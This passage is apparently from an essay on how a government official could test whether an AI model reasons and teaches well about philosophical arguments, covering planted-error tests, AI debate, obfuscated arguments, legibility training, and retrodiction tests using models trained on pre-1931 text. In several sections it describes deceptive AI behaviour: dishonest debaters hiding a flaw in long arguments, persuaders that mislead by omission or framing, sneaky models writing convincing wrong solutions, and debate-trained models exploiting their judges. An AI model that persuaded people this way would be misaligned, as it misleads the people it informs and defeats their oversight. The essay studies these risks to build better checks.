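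Cullen and colleagues also compared 15 essays by seminar students with 44 by students on an introductory philosophy course who had done the same reading. A grader who didn't know who wrote them gave the seminar essays higher scores for structure, accuracy and understanding (*d* = 0.87, interval 0.26 to 1.48).

The students weren't randomly assigned, so the seminar group may have been more motivated. The comparison students also had no other training in analysing arguments, so the benefit may have come from the practice and weekly feedback rather than from the maps. Other recent studies that used the same kind of law school test found only slight gains from mapping. Each student spent roughly 100 hours on the seminar, with three hours of class and about five and a half hours of problem sets a week. The official could manage that, but her ministry couldn't ask it of every citizen affected by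 the policy.

### Planting errors

To measure whether a model teaches people to check arguments, the official could test them on arguments with known errors. Philosophers choose sound arguments on unfamiliar topics, and the model teaches each one to laypeople. After the lessons, the philosophers secretly alter half of the arguments. They might let a word change meaning, turn "some" into "all", or remove a premise that the conclusion needs. Each participant then reads sound and altered versions without the model's help, says which are flawed, and identifies each flaw.

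It isn't enough to count the flaws they catch, because someone who rejects every argument catches all of them. A standard measure of *sensitivity*, written $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime" and unrelated to the effect size *d*), takes false alarms into account:

$$d'=z(\text{share of flaws caught})-z(\text{share of sound arguments rejected})$$

Here $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If participants catch 80% of the flaws and wrongly reject 30% of the sound arguments, $d'$ is 0.84 − (−0.52), or about 1.37. More suspicious participants who catch 95% but wrongly reject 70% score only 1.12. Someone who guesses scores 0. If half of the arguments are flawed, an argument that the first group accepts still has a 22% chance of being flawed.

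To find out how much the model contributed, the official needs a second group who study the same texts alone and a third taught by a good human teacher. If the first group scores 1.37 and the people who study alone score 0.9, the model has added 0.47. One participant's score is very imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.4 after 20 sound and 20 altered arguments, so the official would need dozens of people in each group.

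*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is a large collection of sound and flawed solutions for experiments of this general kind. It covers medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammatical rules. For 191 difficult science questions, specialists checked or rewrote false solutions so that they might fool a non-expert with time to search the web, and recorded where the first error occurred. The paper tested AI models and experts rather than laypeople taught by an AI, and it did not cover philosophy, but its results give the official some idea of what to expect.

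Even experts find such checks difficult. On medical questions chosen because an AI model usually got them wrong, a clinician recognized 44% of the flawed answers and wrongly rejected 8% of the correct ones, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.26. The reviewing clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question and could search the web.

People can recognize that something is wrong without knowing what is wrong. In the same comparison, the clinician was credited with identifying the actual error in only 34% of the flawed answers. GPT-4o recognized flawed science solutions about as well as two stronger models, but was much worse at identifying the errors. The official should therefore give participants credit only when they identify the flaw, because otherwise they might do well by rejecting whatever sounds odd.

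The hardest flaws to identify were in arguments with correct conclusions. In one set of programming problems, the arguments reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons, and experts' descriptions of the errors matched the reference description only 26% of the time. This problem is worse in philosophy, because readers can't use a known wrong answer as a warning of a mistake in the argument. The test should include bad arguments for conclusions that participants already accept.

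A persuasive model might teach people the standard textbook fallacies well while making them less critical of its own views. The official could check for this by testing them on flawed arguments, some for conclusions the model has endorsed and some for conclusions it has rejected. If they catch far fewer flaws in the first group, the model has been persuading them rather than teaching them to check arguments.

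### What can a computer check about God?

A computer can do part of the checking without any feeling of understanding. The best-known example in philosophy is about the logician Kurt Gödel's argument for God's existence. In 1970, Gödel showed notes on it to Dana Scott, another logician, who soon presented a slightly changed version in a seminar. Benzmüller and Scott (2025) write in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* that Scott still regrets this because Gödel had shown him the notes in confidence.

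Gödel's argument concerns "positive" properties, a term it leaves undefined. It assumes that any property a positive property necessarily implies is also positive. It defines a God-like being as one that has every positive property, and assumes that being God-like and existing necessarily are both positive. With a few more premises, it concludes that a God-like being is possible, and therefore that one must exist.

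The mistake was in a definition. Gödel's manuscript defines an *essence* of a thing as a property that necessarily implies every property the thing has. Scott's version adds that the thing must have the essence itself. Without this condition, a property that nothing could have, such as being different from itself, is an essence of everything. This is because it is trivially true that anything with such a property has every other property. Gödel also defined a thing as existing necessarily only if something must have each of its essences. Nothing can be different from itself, so nothing could exist necessarily. But his premises imply that necessary existence is positive and that every positive property is possible, so they contradict each other.

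Philosophers discussed Gödel's ontological argument for about forty years without noticing that it contained a contradiction. In *The Inconsistency in Gödel’s Ontological Argument*, the computer scientists Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report that Leo-II, an automated proof-search program, found the contradiction in 2013. They took a long time to understand the program's reasoning and had to reconstruct it in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs step by step. They also used such programs to verify Scott's version of the argument, which had avoided the contradiction before anyone knew about it.

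This showed that Gödel's original premises can't all be true and that the conclusion of Scott's version follows from its premises. An atheist and a believer can both accept these results without trusting each other's judgment. But someone can still reject a premise of Scott's version, for example by denying that necessary existence is a positive property or that "positive" has a clear meaning. The premises also imply that everything true is necessarily true, which would leave no room for chance, and many people would sooner give up a premise than accept that. Benzmüller and Scott say that proofs depend on possibly controversial assumptions and definitions, sometimes including assumptions about the logic.

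The official could ask for a computer-checked version of page four, but someone would still have to confirm that the formal version means the same as the English one. A single missing clause separates Gödel's contradictory premises from Scott's valid argument. A persuader could formalize a sound argument that closely resembles the one it used, and the program would correctly verify that argument rather than the one on page four.

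### Letting a second AI look for the flaw

If the official can't find a flaw herself, a second model might point it out. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI system decides who is right. They hoped that defending a falsehood would be harder than exposing one. On page four, an opponent could mention the baby due next month, and the official would see the problem at once, even if she would never have thought of the case herself.

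Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for an answer that is wrong about half the time while the judge asks questions. The official reading her six pages is in much the same position as that judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about Covid-19 and half with sceptical views, to judge disputed factual claims about the disease. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments and analysed 507 of their judgments. The table shows the percentage of people's judgments that were correct before and after they heard from the AI systems.

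| Study and format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues: single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues: debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues: single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both studies, debate helped but a single adviser did not. The larger gain is less impressive than it looks, because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. After the debate, the judges were only somewhat more accurate than chance. A weighted vote among several judges was more accurate, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

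Rahman and colleagues' results also show that being convinced by a single adviser was only weak evidence that the adviser was right. Judges who started out wrong ended up agreeing with a correct adviser 74.7% of the time, but judges who started out right still ended up agreeing with an incorrect one 50.7% of the time. A correct adviser was only about 1.5 times as likely to change a judge's mind. Judges' confidence was misleading too. After hearing from one adviser, their Brier score was 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by always answering 50%. After a debate, it was 0.231.

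The official can't easily hand the judging over to another AI model. In one of Carro and colleagues' comparisons, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could have been chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four ways to supervise AI systems, in which debate worked best but all four became less effective as the supervised system became stronger.

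All of these claims had known answers, so one debater was defending the correct one. In philosophy, both debaters may have a valid argument, and the judge then has to choose between premises. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which found benefits from using debate to train models, warns that debate may work differently for value judgments because persuasive or flattering arguments are harder to tell from sound ones. It also predicts that models trained through debate will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the models can do. Debate therefore seems most useful to the official for finding flaws that are obvious once somebody points them out, and least useful for deciding whether premise 1 is true.

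### Errors that nobody can find

Debate relies on someone being able to find the mistake in a bad argument. In 2020, Beth Barnes and colleagues described the *obfuscated arguments* problem, in which a dishonest debater makes a long argument that contains an error, and even an honest, able opponent can't locate it.

Suppose a dishonest debater makes an argument with 100 steps, each of which looks 99% certain to be right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An honest opponent can reasonably say that the argument probably fails, but can't tell the judge which step is wrong. If the opponent picks one, the dishonest debater can reply that it is almost certainly right. The judge may then side with the dishonest debater, because an honest opponent of a sound argument would also fail to find a mistake.

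If exactly one step in a 100-step argument is wrong, a person who checks 20 steps at random has only a 20% chance of checking that one. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a series of small checks by a person can justify accepting an AI's claim. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim however the AI answers, and the person must be reliable enough at carrying it out. More checks reduce the risk of accepting a false claim but increase the risk of mistakenly rejecting a true one. If the person does each check correctly 98% of the time and rejects the claim after any failed check, they will accept a true claim after 50 checks only about 36% of the time.

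Zhang and colleagues limit their method to claims that are definitely true or false. The official could use it to check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether future people should count equally. Splitting up an argument also creates problems. The researchers cite experiments in which each judge saw only one step, and the judgments varied so much that the combined verdict was unreliable. In a philosophical argument, the meaning of a word might shift slightly between steps 12 and 60, and a judge who saw only one of those steps couldn't notice the change.

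Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. One proposed solution is *prover–estimator debate*, in which one system breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other only has to estimate how likely each is to be true, rather than identify the false one. Carro and colleagues list it among the theoretical work on debate, so the official can't yet learn from it how well she would do as a judge. More simply, she could refuse to rely on any argument too long for trained laypeople to reconstruct. That would exclude some good arguments, since a true conclusion may need a long proof, but it would also exclude the arguments in which a persuader could most easily hide a mistake.

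### Training models to write checkable arguments

Developers can also train models to write arguments that are easier to check, which researchers call *legibility* training. Recchia and colleagues describe 2024 experiments by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues on school mathematics problems. A "helpful" model earned rewards for correct solutions, a "sneaky" one for wrong solutions that looked right, and a smaller model learned to tell the two kinds of solution apart. The helpful model got slightly fewer answers right than a model trained only to be correct, but its solutions became easier to check. According to Zhang and colleagues, people working under time pressure also found them easier to check.

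This is almost the opposite of training on approval, which taught the models in Wen and colleagues' experiments to produce errors that people missed. But it worked because every mathematics problem had a known answer, so the researchers knew what to reward. In philosophy, such answers are available only for parts of an argument, such as whether a step is valid. A model trained on those parts might become very clear about its logic without getting better at choosing premises.

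Clarity can also create false confidence. Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which AI explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. Readers may trust a numbered list of premises without checking it, because it looks easy to check. The official could still use the sneaky model to test the lessons, which haven't worked if people who learn from a helpful system can't catch the sneaky one's errors.

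### Misleading without an invalid step

A persuader doesn't need an invalid step to mislead. Consider another argument that the official might receive:

1. A hospital may favour people it can identify over people it can't.
2. The hospital can identify its living patients, but not the people who will be born thirty years from now.
3. So the hospital may favour its living patients over the people who will be born thirty years from now.

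The conclusion follows, and premise 2 is true. Premise 1 may seem reasonable to anyone who thinks of a doctor with a dying patient in front of her. But it also implies that a hospital may cancel a vaccination programme to make its current patients slightly more comfortable, because nobody can identify in advance the people whom vaccines will save. The argument doesn't include this case, and someone who thought of it might well reject premise 1.

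Testing an argument for validity won't reveal this kind of omission, because a valid argument stays valid whatever premises are added. A computer checking validity would pass the argument, and so would a layperson who had learned only to look for invalid steps. She could reconstruct it perfectly the next day and become more confident in it.

Framing works in a similar way. Favouring living patients seems like common sense if the model calls the people in premise 2 "hypothetical people", but callous if it calls them "the children who will use this hospital". The steps are the same, but the wording may change how willing the reader is to accept premise 1.

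The official can make such omissions harder by asking what else each premise would allow and by having a second model argue for the opposite conclusion. If both arguments are valid and both sets of premises look plausible, neither argument settles the question by itself. She can also swap the descriptions of the people involved and see whether participants' verdicts change.

The planted-error test can also cover omissions. In some of the altered versions, the philosophers would leave every step intact but remove the strongest known counterexample to a premise, and participants would have to say what was missing. Omissions are harder to mark than broken steps because philosophers must first agree on which counterexamples matter. The official should score them separately, since a persuader could teach people to catch every invalid step and still leave them unable to notice what it left out.

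## What can questions that were later settled tell us?

In the planted-error test, philosophers know where the flaws are because they put them there. The history of philosophy contains harder material, such as attractive proposals that able people defended for years without seeing the flaws that were discovered later. If a system could find one of these flaws without information about its discovery, the official would have evidence of competence that doesn't depend on what philosophers think today.

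In a *retrodiction test*, a system answers a question that has already been settled, without having seen the answer. The test works like Goldman's eclipse prediction, except that the outcome is already known.

### What counts as settled?

A proof can settle a question by showing that a claim contradicts itself or something everyone accepts. An experiment can settle one by producing a result that a view ruled out. Philosophers can also simply stop defending a view. In the 1930s, the logical positivists held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or testable by experience. By the 1970s, hardly anyone agreed. Critics had raised strong objections, including that the principle seems to fail its own test, but nobody had refuted every version of it. Philosophers' opinions can also change for reasons unrelated to argument.

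The official has a strong answer key only where proof or experiment settled the question. If she marks a system wrong for defending a view that philosophers abandoned but never disproved, she is still measuring agreement with philosophers. Even a strong key usually covers only part of the original question, as the best-known cases show.

The Irish scientist William Molyneux asked the philosopher John Locke whether a man born blind, who had learned to tell a cube from a globe by touch, could tell which was which just by looking if he gained his sight. Locke thought not. According to *Many Molyneux Questions*, he seems to have thought the question was about whether we have one idea of a sphere, shared by sight and touch, or a separate idea for each sense. Three centuries later, Held, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2011), in *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt*, tested people who had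 been blind from birth until surgeons treated them. Each felt an object and then tried to pick it out by sight. They couldn't do this at first, but they learned quickly.

The researchers used large objects on a plain white background so that blurred vision wouldn't explain the failures. Critics replied that newly sighted people may not yet perceive three-dimensional shape well enough to recognize it from different angles. If so, the subjects failed because of poor vision, and the result doesn't show that sight and touch lack a built-in connection. The experiment therefore answers Molyneux's question fairly well but is weaker evidence about what Locke wanted to know.

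Immanuel Kant argued in 1781 that we know without observation that space obeys Euclid's geometry, because that is the form in which human minds perceive things outside them. In the following century, mathematicians developed other geometries and proved that these are consistent if Euclid's is. That alone didn't refute Kant, who never claimed that Euclid's geometry was a matter of pure logic. Einstein's general relativity, which he completed in 1915, was a more serious challenge because it implies that matter curves space. Astronomers found supporting evidence in 1919 when they measured starlight bending around the sun. Kant's defenders can still say he was right about space as we perceive it, and philosophers still argue about whether we can know anything substantial about the world without observing it.

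In the 1920s, the mathematician David Hilbert hoped to find axioms that would decide every mathematical question, and to prove by simple, uncontroversial reasoning that they never lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper ruled out most of this. Gödel proved that if a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for arithmetic and can be listed by a mechanical procedure, then some arithmetical statement can be neither proved nor disproved from them, and they can't prove their own consistency. He allowed that there might be simple reasoning that such axioms can't express. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved arithmetic consistent using a principle that goes beyond ordinary arithmetic. Whether that principle is secure enough for Hilbert's purpose is still a philosophical question.

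*Local realism* is the view that objects have definite properties before anyone measures them, and that nothing done in one place instantly affects another place far away. It looked like a matter of taste until 1964, when the physicist John Bell showed that it has testable consequences. In a simplified version by David Mermin, two particles fly to distant detectors. Each detector has three settings, chosen at random, and flashes red or green. Whenever the detectors have the same setting, they flash the same colour. A local realist would explain this by saying that the particles carry matching instructions, such as red for settings one and two and green for setting three. With two colours for three settings, at least two settings must share a colour, so the detectors should agree at least a third of the time when their settings differ, but quantum mechanics predicts that they will agree only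 a quarter of the time.

Experiments since the 1970s have produced evidence against local realism, and experiments in 2015 closed the main loopholes. Physicists still disagree about which assumption to give up. Some accept influences that travel faster than light, while others deny that a measurement has only one outcome.

A test of two theories of consciousness, published in *Nature* in 2025, settled less. According to global workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with an important role for the front of the brain. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system influence one another, and associates it with the back of the brain. Supporters of both agreed in advance which results would count against them, and researchers then recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking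 at images. They found neither the lasting synchronization at the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicted nor the burst of frontal activity that workspace theory predicted when an image disappeared. Other predictions of both theories held up, and neither side conceded. An examiner could mark an AI system on the individual predictions, but not on which theory is true or why brain activity comes with experience at all, because those questions remain unsettled.

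These cases should also be graded differently. Someone good enough at logic could have found Gödel's theorems in 1930 with pencil and paper, but nobody in 1964 could have worked out by reasoning alone how the particles would behave. A system that derived the one-third limit and asked for a measurement would have done better philosophy than one that confidently rejected local realism without experimental evidence, which would have been right only by luck.

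### A worked case: the probability of "if"

Someone rolls a fair die where you can't see it. How likely is it that if it landed on an even number, it landed on six? Most people say one in three, because six is one of three even numbers. In other words, they answer with the probability of a six *given* an even number. Around 1970 the American philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed that this always works. For any claims A and B, where A has some chance of being true,

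$$P(A\to B)=P(B\mid A)$$

Here $A\to B$ stands for "if A then B". In 1976 David Lewis, another American philosopher, published a proof that the proposal leads to absurd results. He assumed that "if A then B" is true or false like any other claim, and that the equation holds for any reasonable person's probabilities, including those she has after learning something new.

Choose A and B so that A might be true with B or without it. Suppose she learns that B is true. She is now certain of B whether or not A is true, so the equation makes her certain of "if A then B":

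$$P(A\to B\mid B)=P(B\mid A\ \&\ B)=1$$

Suppose she learns instead that B is false. By the same reasoning,

$$P(A\to B\mid \neg B)=P(B\mid A\ \&\ \neg B)=0$$

The probability of any claim is the average of its probability if B is true and its probability if B is false, weighted by how likely each is. So before she learns anything,

$$P(A\to B)=1\times P(B)+0\times P(\neg B)=P(B)$$

But under the proposal, the left side is the probability of B given A, so $P(B\mid A)=P(B)$. This means that A never makes any difference to how likely B is, and in the die example, that 1/3 equals 1/6.

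To earn credit, a system that didn't know Lewis's proof would have to notice that the equation must still hold after someone learns B, and after someone learns that B is false. The rest is elementary probability, and the proof takes only a few minutes to understand. The question is a good one because able philosophers knew all the probability theory involved and still didn't see the problem.

A system should get almost no credit for the right verdict alone. It might say that the proposal is false because "if A then B" just means "either A is false or B is true", which for the die has a probability of 2/3, not 1/3. But this argument assumes a rival theory of "if" without defending it, and that theory gives a strange answer to the ordinary question about the die.

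The examiner should also accept proofs that Lewis didn't give. In a fair lottery with three tickets, the probability that ticket 1 wins given that ticket 3 doesn't is 1/2. The draw has three possible outcomes, each with probability 1/3, so every claim about the draw has probability 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. None has probability 1/2, so none can be what "if ticket 3 doesn't win, ticket 1 does" means. Alan Hájek published a general argument of this kind in 1989. An examiner who looked only for Lewis's steps would fail a system that found this argument.

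The best answers would add that Lewis showed only that the equation conflicts with his assumptions, and that some philosophers have kept the equation by giving up one of them. On one such view, "if" sentences are more or less acceptable rather than true or false. On another, the claim a speaker makes with an "if" sentence depends on what she knows, so it can change when she learns something. A system would overstate Lewis's result if it said he had shown that ordinary people are wrong about the die.

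The official could mark answers this way without having an opinion about "if", and persuasive writing couldn't make up for wrong algebra. However, the system could have learned the answer from Lewis.

### Contamination

*Contamination* is the presence of a test's answers, or close discussion of them, in a model's training data. Lewis's proof is in textbooks and encyclopedias, so nearly any current model should be able to recite it. If 95% of competent systems and 90% of incompetent ones can recite it, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and passing the test is almost no evidence of competence.

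The official also can't just tell a modern model to answer as if it were 1969. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper about a Classical Chinese model trained on text from before 1840, cites research arguing that neither instructions nor further training removes modern ideas from a model that has learned them.

Researchers have therefore begun to train models without any modern text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931, and in *Introducing talkie* they say it is the largest such model they know of. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, present TypewriterLM, whose training text ends in 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on pre-1918 text and mentions Ranke-4B, a family of models whose training texts end at different dates from 1913 to 1946.

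Some of these dates suit the historical cases well. Gödel's paper appeared a few months after talkie's text ends, though he had announced the result at a conference the previous autumn and published a short summary in German. TypewriterLM's text ends before general relativity, so a researcher could ask it whether space must be Euclidean. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a similar test in physics. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes a version in which the examiner gives a model with a 1911 cutoff only the observations available before relativity and sees whether it arrives at principles like Einstein's. The Machina Mirabilis project recently attempted this.

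But the models are still too weak for such questions. Luo and colleagues compared several on school science questions, mostly with four options, and on recalling historical events from before each model's cutoff. The table gives the percentage correct. Answers about events had to include the right year and something that wasn't in the question, and the event scores are for each model's best version.

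| Model | Text ends | Easier science | Harder science | Events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 30.3 | 22.0 | 0.0 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 33.9 | 22.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 5.6 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 6.2 |
| talkie | 1930 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-4B (a small modern model) | 2025 | 77.4 | 51.6 | not tested |

Guessing would get about 25% on the science questions, so on the harder set only talkie did much better than chance. Training on old text also puts these models at a disadvantage on tests written in modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of common sense in nineteenth-century prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, which narrowed the gap between them from 30 percentage points to 14.

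Levine and colleagues came closer to testing for new ideas by showing historical models a few example computer programs and asking them to write more. The models' only correct programs were one line long or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting success, a model that had seen a program for encoding a simple cipher wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus, which suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse a procedure. Finding Gödel's theorems would be much harder, and if talkie failed to do it, we would learn nothing about philosophy that we hadn't already learned from its science scores.

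Future models should be better. Levine and colleagues planned to train one comparable to GPT-3 and estimated that there is enough old text for one comparable to the original ChatGPT, though both would be far behind today's leading systems. Poor scanning is one of the things limiting these models. In their experiments, training on text from conventional scanning software was only 30% as efficient as training on the same text typed out by people, and simple clean-up raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts.

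### How clean is a historical model?

Modern facts also get into the training data in other ways. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt, who first won the presidency in 1932. It can also give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that had started before 1913. The library records gave the year of each journal's first issue, so later volumes got through the filter.

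One way to look for leaks is to measure the probability a model assigns to descriptions of dated events. Luo and colleagues found that for historical models this probability falls around the cutoff and stays low, while for a modern model it stayed roughly flat. This shows that the cutoff mostly worked, but an average over thousands of events could hide a single leaked page about Gödel. They also asked the models directly about events after their cutoffs. Even under lenient marking, no model recalled more than 0.9% of them, but most of the models recalled few events from before their cutoffs either, so asking them was a poor way to detect a leak.

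A wrong answer doesn't prove that no later information leaked into a model's training data. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers describe a second world war as unlikely, although Levine and colleagues found that the model has some knowledge of that war. Knowledge that shows up in one conversation may not affect a model's answer in another.

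Modern influence can also enter when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade talkie's responses, and an earlier, smaller version wrote in modern-style lists after this training. In a philosophy test, the grader might also pass on modern ideas about what makes a good argument. Luo and colleagues avoided much of this by building TypewriterLM's training answers almost entirely from words in old source passages, though they used modern models to select examples and write some of the questions.

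A more basic problem for the official is that none of these models wrote her six pages. If a historical model rediscovered Lewis's proof, that would show what its training method can produce, but she would still know nothing about the model that wrote her pages. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design, on text from the web. A developer could partly solve the official's problem by doing the reverse and building a historical twin of its commercial model. The comparison would be rough, since much of a modern system's skill comes from later training that has no equivalent in old books.

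### Recent, disguised and invented questions

The official can test the model she has with questions that were settled after its training ended, but she has to be careful about dates. *Nature* published the consciousness experiment in April 2025, but the researchers had announced their main results in June 2023, so a model with a 2024 cutoff could have been trained on reports of them. Luo and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's real cutoff can differ from the one its developer reports. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) proposes a similar test for science. That test can fully control which papers a model looks up, but the paper treats answers already stored in the model as an unsolved threat.

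Philosophical questions rarely get a decisive answer, so few such answers will come after any given cutoff. But logicians and decision theorists regularly prove small results. The official could ask them to send her a question and its proof before telling anyone else, then put the question to the model that week. *Reconstruction* (2026) offers a format for a broader test. It gives a model an anonymized list of the works a paper cites, limited to those available before the paper came out, and asks it to recover the paper's main idea. Judges then mark each answer as a match or not, without knowing which system produced it. For most philosophy papers, a match would show only that the model can predict what a philosopher would say next. If the idea is a proof, the official can also check that it is correct.

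A non-expert can disguise a settled question by removing the names and the usual wording. If a system does well on the original but no better than chance on the disguised version, it was probably recognizing the question rather than working out the answer. The disguise might fail, though, because a system could recognize a famous argument from its structure alone.

Lewis's question would work well disguised as a problem about betting. Suppose a bookmaker wants to sell a ticket for every pair of events, A and B. Each ticket pays a dollar or nothing, depending only on what happens, and its fair price must equal the probability of B given A for every customer, whatever news she has heard. He can't design such tickets, for the reason Lewis gave, although the problem doesn't use the word "if".

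The examiner can then change one rule, so that the bookmaker refunds the price whenever A doesn't happen. Now he can do it, because the ticket is an ordinary conditional bet whose fair price is the probability of B given A. A system that understood Lewis's proof would see that the refund removes the assumption that every ticket simply wins or loses, but one that only recognized the proof under the disguise and recited its conclusion would get this second version wrong.

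Wholly invented problems better ensure that a system hasn't already read the answer, because only the examiner knows it. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests artificial worlds with hidden laws, in which a system has to invent a theory that nobody has published. A philosophical counterpart might be an invented legal code or a set of principles for dividing goods, with a contradiction that appears only when someone combines four of its clauses. However, people who invent puzzles know what kind of solution they are looking for, so such problems are probably easier than historical ones.

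### How many questions would be enough?

The verdicts on Molyneux, Kant, Hilbert, local realism and Stalnaker were all some form of "no", so a program that always answered "no" would get all five right. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes the same problem in science. Researchers often accept a simplified model of a complex system if the model correctly predicts its own future states. A model that represents every state as zero predicts them perfectly but contains no information about the system, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. The paper proposes running deliberately empty candidates through a test before trusting it.

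The official should also prevent a program that rejects every proposal from passing, so she needs attractive proposals that turned out to be correct. In 1928, for example, Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked whether the standard rules of basic logic are enough to derive every logically valid formula. Gödel proved the next year that they are.

Suppose she finds twelve good questions, half with the answer "yes". A system that guesses has 4,096 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, and in 79 of them it gets at least ten right. The chance is therefore

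$$\frac{66+12+1}{4096}\approx 1.9\%$$

Ten or more correct answers are more convincing when only one system is tested than when they come from the best of many. If fifty companies enter systems that only guess, there is about a 62% chance that at least one will score that well, and that company will advertise the result.

Scoring better than chance also isn't enough to show competence, because an incompetent system could pick up hints in the wording. Suppose such a system gets 60% of these questions right and a competent one gets 75%. About 39% of competent systems and 8% of incompetent ones would then score at least ten out of twelve, so a competent system would be about 4.7 times as likely to pass. The test would be useful, but it would fail most competent systems. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 68, about 96% of competent systems and 6% of incompetent ones would pass, but philosophy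 probably can't supply 100 questions that are clearly settled, independent of one another and unknown to the system.

The official can learn more from each question by grading the reasons as well as the answer. The eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley also answered "no" to Molyneux's question, and most of the evidence since has supported that answer. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux's Question*, he thought that sight and touch were so different that a seen line and a felt line could never combine to make a longer one. The experiment with newly sighted people does not support that claim. A system that answered "no" for Berkeley's reason should score well below one that said "probably no, because people have to learn the connection" and predicted that they would learn it quickly.

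If a question was settled by proof, a marker or a computer can check each step. If it was settled by experiment, the official can ask whether the system named the decisive observation in advance and what probability it gave to each result. Markers who know the settled answer may read it into a vague response, so they should write the marking scheme before they see any responses. They should also mark some deliberately vague responses without knowing which ones are vague, because the scheme is too generous if those responses score well.

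### Are settled questions like ethical ones?

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), the British philosopher Bertrand Russell remarked that once definite knowledge of a subject becomes possible, people stop calling it philosophy. Astronomy and the study of the mind were once part of philosophy, and Newton called his book on physics *The Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy*. The questions that remain in philosophy are mostly those that proof and experiment haven't settled. A retrodiction test therefore draws its questions from the part of philosophy that became mathematics, physics or psychology, and the official's question about people not yet born may never move into fields like these.

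Ethics contains some proofs. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius later proved similar results about future populations, in which no theory can satisfy all of several principles that most people find hard to give up. These results are much closer to the official's question than results about dice or particles. She could ask a system whether a new set of such principles is consistent, and a logician could check its answer.

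But such a proof shows only that one of the principles must be rejected. People who accept Arrhenius's theorems still disagree about which one, and there is no settled answer to check their choices against. Their disagreement looks very much like the one about whether the unborn should count equally.

The other possibility is to use moral questions that people have settled by consensus, such as whether slavery is wrong. A researcher could take a model trained only on text from before 1780, when slavery was legal almost everywhere in the European colonies, and see whether it works out that slavery is wrong. The result would be interesting but hard to interpret. Opponents of slavery had already published good arguments by then, so the model might just repeat one. Revolts, wars and economic change also helped end slavery, so its end is weaker evidence of what argument alone can settle.

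On Carlsmith's account of philosophy, the standard is what people would accept on reflection. By that standard, a moral consensus that has survived long and open criticism deserves more weight than the decline of logical positivism, and may be the closest thing to reflective endorsement that anyone can observe. But the official would still be choosing questions on which people today are confident and marking the answers by today's opinion. An official who built such a test in 1780 would have given low marks to a system that condemned practices her society took for granted.

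## Does skill on checkable questions carry over to philosophy?

The official can check how well a model handles logic, forecasts and questions that proof or experiment has settled. She can't check its answer to her own question, about people not yet born, in the same way. The test results are relevant to her question only if a system that reasons well where people can check its answers also reasons well where they can't. Researchers call this carry-over *transfer*.

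If skill on checkable questions doesn't carry over to philosophy, tests of that skill become less informative as developers train systems to pass them. Suppose that 90% of philosophically competent systems and 30% of incompetent ones pass a hard mathematics exam, so competent systems are three times as likely to pass. Developers then train all their systems intensively on mathematics, and the pass rates rise to 95% and 85%. If the training taught the incompetent systems nothing about philosophy, a pass is now almost worthless as evidence, because competent systems are only about 1.1 times as likely to pass. If the training made most of the incompetent systems competent, few incompetent ones are left to worry about.

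### Choosing rules of reasoning by their results

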